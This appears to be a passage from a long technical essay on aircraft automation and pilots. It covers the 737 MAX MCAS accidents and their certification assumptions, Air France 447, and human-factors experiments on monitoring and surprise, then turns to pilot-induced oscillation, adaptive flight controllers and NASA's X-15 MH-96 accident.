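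Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. When flight tests revealed a similar problem at low speed, engineers raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. When the pilot trimmed against it with the electric switches, it stopped, waited five seconds, and started again if the reading was still high. MCAS did not adapt, and each activation had a firm limit, but nothing limited the total, so with a persistent false reading it could keep pushing the nose down until the stabiliser ran out of travel.

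In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, pull back on the column and trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and use two switches to cut power to the trim motor. Airlines' pilot manuals did not explain MCAS, because Boeing expected crews to treat a malfunction like any other runaway.

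In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee wrote that federal guidance had allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. In the version that entered service, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second at low speed. At that rate, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees by ten seconds.

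#### Three crews

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali in a MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, began at takeoff, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Another pilot was in the cockpit's spare seat. When MCAS started pushing the nose down, the crew eventually stopped it with the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

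The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. They faced the same stick shaker and conflicting displays, and then MCAS activated. The captain trimmed against it more than 20 times, each time reversing much of its effect, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

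In November the FAA ordered airlines to tell their crews how to recognise the failure and to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked. On 10 March 2019, shortly after they took off from Addis Ababa, their left sensor's reading rose to about 75 degrees. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, they moved the switches to cutout. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and accelerating, with the engines still near takeoff power. The air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew appear to have restored electric trim to get the nose up, which also restored MCAS. It activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

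How much blame the Ethiopian pilots deserve is disputed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. That may be fair, but the safety assessment had to work for the pilots airlines actually employed. The crew had also taken the main step that the FAA's order required, but by then it was no longer enough to make the aircraft flyable.

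#### What the investigators found

The NTSB examined the certification assumptions in September 2019, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but it had produced the movement directly instead of simulating the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause it in practice. The pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no warnings that speed or altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had all of these alerts, and the NTSB concluded that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Its seven recommendations included asking the FAA to make manufacturers account for the combined effect of all the alerts that one fault might cause, and to develop better ways of validating assumptions about pilots.

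The Joint Authorities Technical Review, by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, followed a month later. It found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Boeing had spread the information across several documents and did not update all of them as the design changed. Many FAA staff therefore did not know how powerful the system had become, which left little chance to question the assumptions about the crew. The panel also wanted regulators to use human-factors specialists much more.

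Boeing changed the software before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It activates only once per episode of high angle of attack, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column. With these limits, the software does work that the original safety assessment had left to the crew.

#### What the law changed

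The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, strengthened federal oversight and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can affect the flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed a rule to carry out part of the Act. Congress also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. It later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Being able to silence such warnings would have helped the crew of Qantas Flight 72.

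The Act also instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times to them, and the FAA says its 2024 guidance does so. Manufacturers should now consider whether several failures at once would affect the crew's performance. If pilots might not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer should identify which tasks or systems need changing. Both points apply closely to the MAX. But the guidance keeps the qualitative assumption, and it lets manufacturers assume that the indications are fully available, apart from the system failures being indicated. On Flight 72, the panel failed to show a fault in the half of the faulty unit that mattered, though it did show one in the other half.

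The General Aviation Manufacturers Association also reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents and made 15 of its own, on topics such as response times and how to choose representative pilots for tests (GAMA, 2023). The next year it published an optional method for companies to predict crew errors during design (GAMA, 2024). Broderick, in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, reported that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

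### Air France 447

The MAX crews had to counteract an active system, whereas the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their autopilot but had an aircraft they could have flown. On 1 June 2009, their A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to alternate law, which no longer prevented a stall. At first, the crew only had to hold the usual pitch attitude and engine power until the tubes cleared, which took about a minute.

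Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Then the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning returned. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

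The captain of Flight 72, in the same type of aircraft, still had two steady sets of instruments to compare with his own. On Flight 447, the ice affected more than one source at almost the same time, so the crew had much less to check against.

France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had no training in manual flight at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Cummings (2014), an engineer who studies how people work with automation, makes a similar point in her opinion article *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* She argues that pilots become experts by using their knowledge in very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

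The BEA also studied thirteen earlier cases of lost airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft. All the crews had kept control, although some had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. So before the accident there was plenty of evidence for the assumption that pilots could cope, but also some that they were not coping in the way the designers expected.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

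Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such difficulties should be expected. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job, but leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are mainly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

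Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at controlling it by hand. The operator will probably have to take over just when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in well before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm goes off has no time to do this.

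If engineers chose the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, the person monitoring it can't easily check those decisions as they happen. People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour, and Cummings puts it at 20 to 30 minutes.

These problems get worse as automation improves, because reliable automation gives the operator fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training. According to Rosenkrans, David Woods told the pilots' forum in 2012 that relying on pilots to step in would become less effective "because the automation worked so well".

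Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators and share the work in pairs, so her argument does not prove that they will fail. Several experiments give a better idea of where problems occur.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) tested how well people monitor an automatic system. Its 24 volunteers, who were not pilots, did a tracking task and managed fuel while the system checked the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, volunteers performed very well whether or not the reliability changed. So part of the problem in the first experiment was that volunteers reasonably gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need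 it, as an airline pilot does when turning from a dependable autopilot to the radio and the fuel plan.

Professional pilots can miss things too. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots closely watched the basic flight instruments, but often failed to check which mode the automation was in and missed changes it had made by itself. That would matter with an adaptive system, which may change its settings while keeping the aircraft on course.

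Surprise affects how pilots respond once they have noticed a problem. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they had all practised: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events were presented as in a routine check, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues similarly found that 20 airline pilots had more trouble following the principles of stall recovery when the stall came as a surprise.

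Lack of practice seems to harm pilots' thinking more than their handling. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested 16 airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, if a little rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. This weakens the assumption that pilots will recognise a failure, and hand-flying practice alone may not restore that skill.

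All these samples are small, and pilots probably do better in simulators than they would in flight, because they know that something is likely to go wrong and that nobody will die. Tests of this size also cannot measure the reliability that the safety classes imply. If all 20 pilots in such an experiment had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. The experiments do, however, establish that routine checks overestimate how well pilots will respond to an unexpected emergency.

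Regulators have long known about the general problem. Accidents and incidents led the FAA to set up a team on crews and cockpit automation, which reported in 1996. The FAA recalled this history when it proposed a new autopilot rule in 2004.

### Counting rescues

Accidents and experiments on failure leave out what pilots get right, so this evidence does not show that aircraft would be safer without them. The best-known success is US Airways Flight 1549 in January 2009. Birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after takeoff from New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. Cummings credits both the captain's judgement in choosing the river and the aircraft's automation, which helped to hold the right speed and pitch during the descent.

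*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a working group of FAA, industry and academic specialists, examined both pilots' errors and their contributions to safety. The group reviewed accident and incident reports, along with observers' records from more than 9,000 ordinary airline flights. Pilots had made manual handling errors in well over half of the accidents. But the group's first finding was that pilots often reduce safety risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. Crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about one in five ordinary flights.

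Holbrook and colleagues at NASA built on that figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Between 2007 and 2016, airlines made about 244 million jet departures and had 388 accidents. Human error is commonly said to play a part in 80% of accidents, which would be about 310 of these. If pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so about 49 million times. That would be roughly 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident involving human error. Holbrook and colleagues argue that designers who study only failures will misjudge what they lose when they remove the person.

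They are right that the failures alone are a poor guide, but the ratio compares malfunctions of every size, many of which would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, with only the few pilot errors that ended in accidents. Comparing ordinary errors with ordinary malfunctions gives a very different ratio. Dismukes and Berman watched crews on 60 airline flights for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) and recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure, or about 15 per flight. The crews caught fewer than one in five. At 15 errors and one-fifth of a malfunction per flight, pilots make 75 errors for every malfunction they manage. This ratio is equally unfair, but to pilots, because most of the errors were also harmless.

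Nobody knows how many rescues pilots make, and official records certainly miss many. After an accident, investigators study the flight recorders and publish a report, while a rescue usually ends with a normal landing. Pilots may not think the rescue worth reporting, or may not know what they have prevented. When a crew dislikes the look of an approach and goes around early, there is no record of the accident that might have followed. Airlines also search their flight data mostly for exceeded limits, and a good intervention often keeps the aircraft within them.

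For example, the Lion Air crew from Bali were the first known to have stopped MCAS on a passenger flight, but their logbook entry mentioned neither the continuous stick shaker nor their use of the cutout switches. As a result, neither the engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight nor the crew who flew it the next morning knew how serious the problem had been. If the engineers had happened to fix the fault, probably nobody outside the airline would ever have counted the rescue.

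Counts of pilot error have the opposite bias, because when a machine fails and the crew does not save the aircraft, investigators often record a crew error even if the machine created the danger. Both MAX accidents can appear in the statistics this way. Rescues also sometimes correct a mistake that the same pilots made a minute earlier and that a machine might not have made.

Testing the assumption behind a safety class would require finding every crew that met a particular malfunction and counting how many coped. The investigation of Flight 447 came close to this with its thirteen earlier cases, though it could use only the events with enough data. Three crews are known to have faced MCAS driven by a false sensor reading, and two of them lost the aircraft. Three cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and other crews may have recovered without anyone reporting it. But if pilots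 failed once in 10,000 times, two losses would be expected only after about 20,000 crews had met the fault, nearly all of them without anyone noticing.

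## Why does pilot coupling make the combined system hard to analyse?

A pilot flying by hand watches how the aircraft responds and adjusts the stick, so pilot and aircraft form a feedback loop in which each reacts to the other. Engineers call this pilot coupling, and it can make the pair behave quite differently from the aircraft alone. *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, a 1984 lecture by Harper and Cooper on how aircraft handle, describes an aircraft that responds to a pitch command without overshoot, yet oscillates when a pilot tries to land it. An engineer who sees only the aircraft's own response expects it to land well, but the pilot rates it as poor because he or she experiences the whole loop.

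To analyse the loop, engineers need a mathematical description of the pilot, which is hard to write because pilots change how they fly to suit the aircraft. Engineers have a good method for handling this in ordinary aircraft, but it depends on the aircraft staying the same.

### A pilot and an ordinary aircraft

In the 1950s and 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied how people steer different kinds of vehicle. If the stick sets the vehicle's position directly, people move the stick smoothly and gradually. If it sets a rate, they move it in proportion to the error. If it sets an acceleration, they anticipate by reacting to how fast the error is changing. As a result, person and vehicle together behave in much the same way in all three cases.

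McRuer's crossover model describes this combined behaviour. As Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, write it, the pilot's response Yₕ multiplied by the aircraft's response Yₚ is

YₕYₚ = ωc e^(−τs)/s

Dividing by s means adding up over time, and e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds. Suppose the pilot is trying to hold a bank angle, and let E be the gap between the angle the pilot wants and the actual angle φ. The same equation then reads

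φ′(t) = ωc E(t − τ)

so the pair closes the gap at a rate proportional to what the gap was τ seconds ago. With ωc at 3 radians per second, a gap of 1 degree leads to a correction of 3 degrees per second. The delay includes the time the pilot takes to see, decide and move.

Now suppose the gap rises and falls as a wave of frequency ω. The correction is ωc/ω times as large as the wave, so the two are equal when ω = ωc, which is the crossover frequency. The correction also comes late. It lags by 90 degrees (a quarter of a cycle) because it builds up over time, and by a further ωτ radians because of the delay. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees, the correction reinforces the error instead of reducing it. The phase margin is the distance from that point at the crossover frequency:

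phase margin = 90° − ωcτ × 57.3°

With a delay τ of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency ωc of 3 rad/s, the phase margin is about 38 degrees. If a fault then makes the aircraft respond 60% more strongly to the same stick movement, ωc rises to 4.8 rad/s and the margin falls to about 7 degrees until the pilot readjusts. The loop loses stability when ωcτ reaches π/2, which happens here at an ωc of about 5.2 rad/s.

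| Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Phase margin | Size of a swing one cycle later |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 38° | About one-seventh |
| 4.8 | 7° | About three-quarters |
| 5.2 | 0° | Unchanged |
| 6.0 | −13° | Nearly half as large again |

Extra delay has a similar effect. Harper and Cooper report that in an otherwise good aircraft, pilots hardly notice a delay of 0.15 seconds during aggressive manoeuvres, but the delay causes a substantial oscillation when they try to hold the nose on a chosen point. In the crossover model, adding 0.15 seconds to the original 0.3-second delay cuts the margin at 3 radians per second from 38 degrees to about 13.

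The model applies to pilots who have finished adapting. Harper and Cooper mention pilots who learned on nosewheel aircraft and then have to master the rudder on a tailwheel aircraft. Their learning time may vary greatly, but their final skill varies much less. One formula can therefore represent many trained pilots, but it does not describe how they adapt. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) warn in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that such models may not perform as expected when something goes wrong with the aircraft.

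Pilots' inputs also contain an irregular part that engineers call the remnant, which the formula leaves out. The remnant makes the combined system nondeterministic even if the software is deterministic.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

When the margin runs out, pilot and aircraft together produce a sustained, unwanted oscillation called a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). This tends to happen when the pilot is trying hardest. Tohidi and Yildiz note that tasks needing close attention lead people to make strong corrections, which raises ωc. If the error then grows, pilots naturally correct even more strongly. Easing off would usually reduce the oscillation, but that is hard to do a few metres above a runway.

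Engineers usually sort these oscillations into three categories:

- Category I: pilot and aircraft both behave roughly linearly, and too much gain or delay is enough to explain the oscillation.
- Category II: a control surface also reaches a limit on how far or how fast it can move.
- Category III: the aircraft or the pilot's behaviour changes abruptly, for example when the flight control system switches modes, so that the pilot's habits no longer fit the aircraft.

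Limits on speed are especially troublesome. Suppose the actuator, the device that moves the control surface, can manage 15 degrees per second. Take the loop with ωc at 4.8, in which small swings die out. If the pilot's commands ask for 9.3 degrees of surface movement each way, once every two seconds, the surface would have to reach 29 degrees per second to follow them. Instead it zigzags at 15, lags the command by about 36 degrees and covers about two-thirds of the distance. The loop already lags by 144 degrees at this frequency, so the total is now 180. The reduced movement of the surface exactly offsets the loop's amplification, which is about one and a half times at this frequency, and the swing sustains itself. Smaller swings die out and larger ones grow. (These figures treat the zigzag as a smooth wave, which is a standard approximation.)

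This loop would therefore appear stable in a test with gentle inputs, and the danger would be missed. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, found a similar problem in a model of the X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft. Their pilot model had a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the actuator was limited to 15 degrees per second. The simulated aircraft settled down after a small disturbance but went into a lasting oscillation after a larger one. They call such an oscillation "hidden" because a search that starts close to steady flight never finds it, and they warn that simple computer simulation can therefore mislead engineers.

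Andrievsky and colleagues say limits on actuator speed are generally recognised as the main factor in pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), and cite press reports on the crashes of an American YF-22 in 1992 and a Swedish Gripen in 1993. They simulated only one aircraft, with one fixed set of pilot settings, so their result shows that hidden oscillations can occur but not how common they are.

Pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is hard to predict even when the controller is fixed. According to *A theoretical basis for adverse aircraft-pilot coupling*, no quantitative method reliably predicts how likely a piloted aircraft is to develop it. The study used a simulator to vary the force and sensitivity of a powered sidestick and the aircraft's lag in roll. One specific combination of these strongly affected whether oscillations occurred and whether they could be repeated. The paper proposes a new measure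 of PIO risk, which agreed with existing severity ratings for a set of other aircraft configurations.

### When the controller adapts as well

Habboush and Yildiz (2022) note in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* that several flight tests have revealed unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers, and NASA's tests on an F/A-18 included cases of PIO. An adaptive controller could instead make the pilot's job easier if it kept a damaged aircraft close to its reference model. The pilot would then have little to readjust to, and the crossover model would still apply.

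This can happen when the pilot and the controller both correct the same fault. Suppose damage halves the effect of the control surfaces, so that ωc falls from 3 to 1.5. The aircraft feels sluggish, and the pilot doubles the size of each stick movement, which brings ωc back to 3. Meanwhile, the controller detects the loss and doubles its own commands to the surfaces. Either correction alone would have been right, but together they raise ωc to 6, past the limit of 5.2, and swings grow by nearly half in each cycle of just over a second. The pilot now has to undo a correction that was appropriate a few seconds earlier.

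In this example each side changes only once, but in flight the changes can continue. In the adaptation law from the first section, k′ = γ(p − pₘ)p, the gain k changes only while the aircraft is rolling. In calm air the aircraft rolls mostly because the pilot commands it to, so the pilot's commands drive the adaptation. A pilot who corrects sharply and one who corrects gently can leave the controller with different gains after identical damage. The new gain changes how the aircraft responds to the next command, the pilot adjusts to that response, and the adjusted commands affect how the gain changes next.

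Engineers normally avoid this difficulty by analysing the pilot and the controller separately. To prove that the controller's tracking error dies away, they treat the pilot's command as a bounded external signal. To analyse the pilot, they treat the aircraft's dynamics as fixed. In the combined loop, the command depends on what the aircraft has just done, so a growing oscillation produces growing commands. The stick's stops keep these commands bounded, but they are still bounded when the stick is swinging from stop to stop and the aircraft may be close to out of control.

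Another approach is to freeze the controller's gain at many values and test the loop at each one. Even if the loop is stable in every test, it can still be unstable when the gain varies. For example, suppose a simplified aircraft rocks about wings-level without damping. Its roll angle φ follows φ″ = −4φ at high gain and φ″ = −φ at low gain. At either setting, a swing of 1 degree stays at 1 degree, and the slightest damping would make it die out.

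If the setting is strong whenever the wings are returning to level and weak whenever they are moving away, the swings grow. Starting from rest at 1 degree, the aircraft passes through level at 2 degrees per second and stops at 2 degrees on the other side. The next swing reaches 4 degrees and the one after that 8. A little damping would slow this growth without stopping it.

This requires the setting to complete two cycles in each full swing of the aircraft. An adaptation law like the one above can produce that rhythm because it multiplies two signals. If both oscillate at the same frequency, part of their product oscillates at twice that frequency. Whether the timing does any harm depends on the pilot and controller.

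If the gain changes slowly enough compared with the aircraft's motion, tests with the gain frozen become a good guide again. But slow learning means the pilot has to cope for longer with an aircraft that handles badly.

### What the proofs cover

Researchers first tried to analyse the whole loop mathematically by letting only one side adapt. *Stability Limit of Human-in-the-Loop Model Reference Adaptive Control Architectures* (Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, 2018) combines an adaptive controller with a linear pilot model that has a reaction delay but doesn't adapt. It works out when the combination is stable and illustrates the result with a numerical flight example rather than tests with people.

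The roll controller from the first section shows why there is a limit on how strongly a pilot can correct errors. Suppose its learning works perfectly, so that the aircraft exactly follows the reference model pₘ′ = −2pₘ + 2r. A pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds tries to hold a bank angle by commanding a roll rate of K degrees per second for every degree of error. The loop becomes unstable if K exceeds about 3.6. Better learning cannot raise this limit, which comes from the pilot and the reference model. A designer who chooses the reference model without considering the pilot may therefore build in an oscillation that the controller will reproduce.

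Tohidi and Yildiz modelled the reverse case, in which the pilot adapts while flying an aircraft with a fixed controller. Ronald Hess's models from 2009 and 2016 had based the rules for the pilot's adaptation on expert knowledge. Tohidi and Yildiz derived them mathematically by treating the pilot as a model reference adaptive controller whose reference model is the crossover model. The pilot's gains change until pilot and aircraft together respond as McRuer's formula predicts.

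The stability proof assumes that the aircraft is linear, that the delay is known and constant, and that some set of pilot gains can produce the ideal response. Under these conditions, the error dies away and everything stays bounded, provided the delay is below a certain limit. The theorem guarantees that this limit exists but does not give its value, which depends partly on the starting conditions.

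In a test of the model, 11 students used a joystick and a laptop to follow a moving target. After 70 seconds the simulated vehicle changed. In one version, its gain rose by half and its natural damping fell by half. The model's output was almost always between the students' lowest and highest outputs, and it stayed fairly close to their average.

Tohidi and Yildiz's statistical test is less convincing. For each student, they averaged the difference between model and student over the whole run, and they found no significant difference from zero in any of six conditions. But differences in opposite directions cancel in such an average, and the target moved back and forth around zero. A model that oscillated while the student held steady could have passed. They also took the crossover frequency of 4.5 for this vehicle from earlier experiments, while the delay of 0.3 seconds was the participants'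 average. By the formula above, these values leave a margin of only 13 degrees. Using the model to predict PIO in trained pilots would be risky on this evidence.

Habboush and Yildiz model both the pilot and the automation as adaptive. Their 2022 model adds a reaction delay to their earlier published version. They assume that the pilot knows the undamaged aircraft well and knows the length of the delay, and that the stick has limited travel. They prove that all signals stay bounded and that the pilot's tracking error settles within a certain range, again if the delay is below some limit.

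That limit depends on how fast the pilot adapts. Faster adaptation reduces errors, but it also shortens the longest delay for which the proof holds. If this trade-off applies to real people, a pilot who adapts quickly to a damaged aircraft could be closer to instability than one who adapts slowly. The proof doesn't establish this, however, because a system that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still be stable.

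Habboush and Yildiz tried the model on a simulated Boeing 747 cruising at 40,000 feet, with a pilot delay of 0.3 seconds. The aircraft was already unstable without its controller, and after 35 seconds the controls lost 40% of their effect. With a fast-learning controller, the pitch angle followed the target well. When they made one of the controller's learning rates a hundred times slower, tracking became much worse, and the pilot's commands oscillated rapidly between their limits. So slowing the learning to make frozen tests more trustworthy could cause the oscillation that the tests are meant to rule out.

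The theorem doesn't exclude commands that swing between their limits, since these are still bounded. No people took part in this study, so it is still unknown whether pilots adapt as the model describes when the controller is adapting too.

### Sharing control

Changing what the pilot does can also reduce the problem. Eraslan and colleagues tested two arrangements based on "capacity for maneuver", their term for how much control movement remains before the actuators reach their limits.

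In one arrangement, a fixed autopilot flies until something fails and then the pilot takes over. Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, tested this arrangement using a joystick and a desktop simulation. The failure made the aircraft slower to respond and added a 0.2-second delay. A sound signalled participants to take over immediately, after 1.1 seconds or after 5.5 seconds. The 1.1-second signal came when a formula based on the remaining control movement detected the failure.

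The average tracking error was 354 with the immediate alert, 348 with the alert at 1.1 seconds and 383 with the late one, compared with 478 for the autopilot alone. The first two results are too close to separate. But the handover was much smoother with the alert at 1.1 seconds. Eraslan and colleagues found that error rose by 26 with that alert from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it, compared with 82 with the immediate alert and 216 with the late one. With a milder failure and only three participants, there was no clear advantage.

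Eraslan and colleagues propose that pilots sense how much control movement remains and take over when that amount changes abnormally. But participants in the experiment did not have to sense this, because they heard a sound when it was time to act. They also knew that an alert was coming, and reacted to it in about one second. The experiment therefore supports the timing of the alert more than the theory of how pilots notice a failure.

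In the other arrangement, an adaptive autopilot stays in control and the pilot supervises it. The pilot uses a lever to set how strongly the autopilot holds back to keep its actuators away from their limits. The more it holds back, the less closely the aircraft follows its commands. Pilot and controller still influence each other, but the pilot makes occasional decisions instead of continuous corrections and so is outside the fast loop in which PIO occurs.

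Eraslan and colleagues combine earlier proofs for the adaptive controller into a stability argument, but omit the details. The argument does not model the person who chooses the setting.

Ten people from the earlier experiment tried this arrangement with a simulated F-16 whose controls dropped to 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. With their help, the autopilot followed its commands more accurately than any of three autopilots working alone, and it kept more control movement in reserve. It did best when it also received an estimate of the failure's severity. The computer supplied this estimate automatically, with a set error, although Eraslan and colleagues present it as the contribution of a pilot who understands the situation.

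The participants also had help from sounds and coloured lines that indicated when a failure had occurred and how bad it was, and their training had included suitable settings for single failures. They could choose settings from 1 to 20, whereas the closest automatic competitor used a fixed setting of 50. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from human judgement and how much from a better setting. If software could choose the setting equally well, the experiment would support automating the supervisor too. Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step and want larger studies with experienced pilots and realistic simulators.

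### Taking the pilot out of the loop

If software replaces the pilot who steers, much of this difficulty disappears. Engineers can read the software's rules, its delay can be much shorter than a person's, and it has no remnant. With a delay of 0.05 seconds instead of 0.3, the loop with ωc at 3 has a margin of about 81 degrees, and the same 60% rise in the aircraft's response reduces it only to about 76. Actuator limits still matter, and if the new software also adapts, the loop still has two adapting parts. But engineers can inspect both and repeat the same test.

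They would also lose much of their evidence. Harper and Cooper point out that pilots compensate for differences between aircraft, so how well they perform a task reveals little about those differences. The extra effort shows up in the pilot's workload instead. If an aircraft's response rises by 60% and the pilot eases off to match, the recorded flight path may look normal. An autopilot with a fixed gain might not ease off, and the loop would then stay at 4.8. A good record with pilots aboard is evidence about the pilot and aircraft together, so it can't simply be credited to the aircraft when a different pilot or an automatic system is flying it.

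If partial transfer still leaves a person on board to take over in an emergency, the loop between pilot and aircraft can return at any time. It would probably return just after a failure, when the controller may have been changing its gains for some time and the pilot has had no chance to adapt to them. The crossover model doesn't cover those first seconds because it describes pilots who have already adapted.

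## What happened when test pilots flew adaptive controllers?

Pilots have occasionally flown adaptive controllers in full-size aircraft since the 1950s. In 2011, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues wrote in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that half a century of sporadic research had left designers with relatively little flight data. The available data come mostly from four NASA programmes and show how pilots and adaptive controllers affect each other.

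### The X-15

The rocket-powered X-15 flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 250,000 feet. The air there is too thin for the tail surfaces to work, so the pilot steered with small thrusters. No single gain could suit both the lowest and highest parts of the flight.

One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Honeywell. Like the model reference adaptive control (MRAC) described in the first section, it contained a model of the desired response. To make the aircraft follow that model closely, it raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation, then held the gain near that level. It did not use the error between aircraft and model to adjust the gain, as MRAC does. It settled on a high gain in thin air and was supposed to lower it as the air thickened.

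On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment interfered with the controller and some of the instruments. Near the top, the nose began to drift off its heading. A needle on the attitude display could show either roll or sideslip, which is the angle between the nose and the direction of travel. It was showing roll, but Adams apparently read it as sideslip and turned the nose further off heading. The aircraft came back into the atmosphere sideways and began to spin while travelling at about five times the speed of sound.

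The aircraft came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive. Adams might still have recovered, but the MH-96 drove the aircraft into a rapid pitching oscillation and failed to lower its gain as the air grew denser. The oscillation grew until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

The accident board judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications, possibly because of distraction, a misread display or vertigo. The mistake was easy to make because the same needle could show either one. Ground controllers could not warn him because they could not see his heading. The MH-96 prevented him from recovering, although it had not turned the aircraft sideways.

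The changes that followed dealt mostly with the pilot and the displays. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening for sensitivity to vertigo. NASA also gave the ground controllers an attitude display. The X-15 then made eight more successful flights.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's strange behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They then proposed a replacement controller with a proof of stability, and returned to the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). A better controller might well have prevented the final oscillation, but simulating the controls cannot show whether Adams would have read the needle correctly.

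Later NASA work puts more weight on how the problems combined. In a review, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues set out to analyse how the people and the automatic systems interacted. In a conference paper, Orr, Statler and Barshi concluded that failures of power, flight control and instruments had altered the aircraft's behaviour and substantially affected the pilot's decisions. If so, dividing the blame between the pilot and the machine is misleading, because the electrical fault affected both.

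### Neural networks on an F-15

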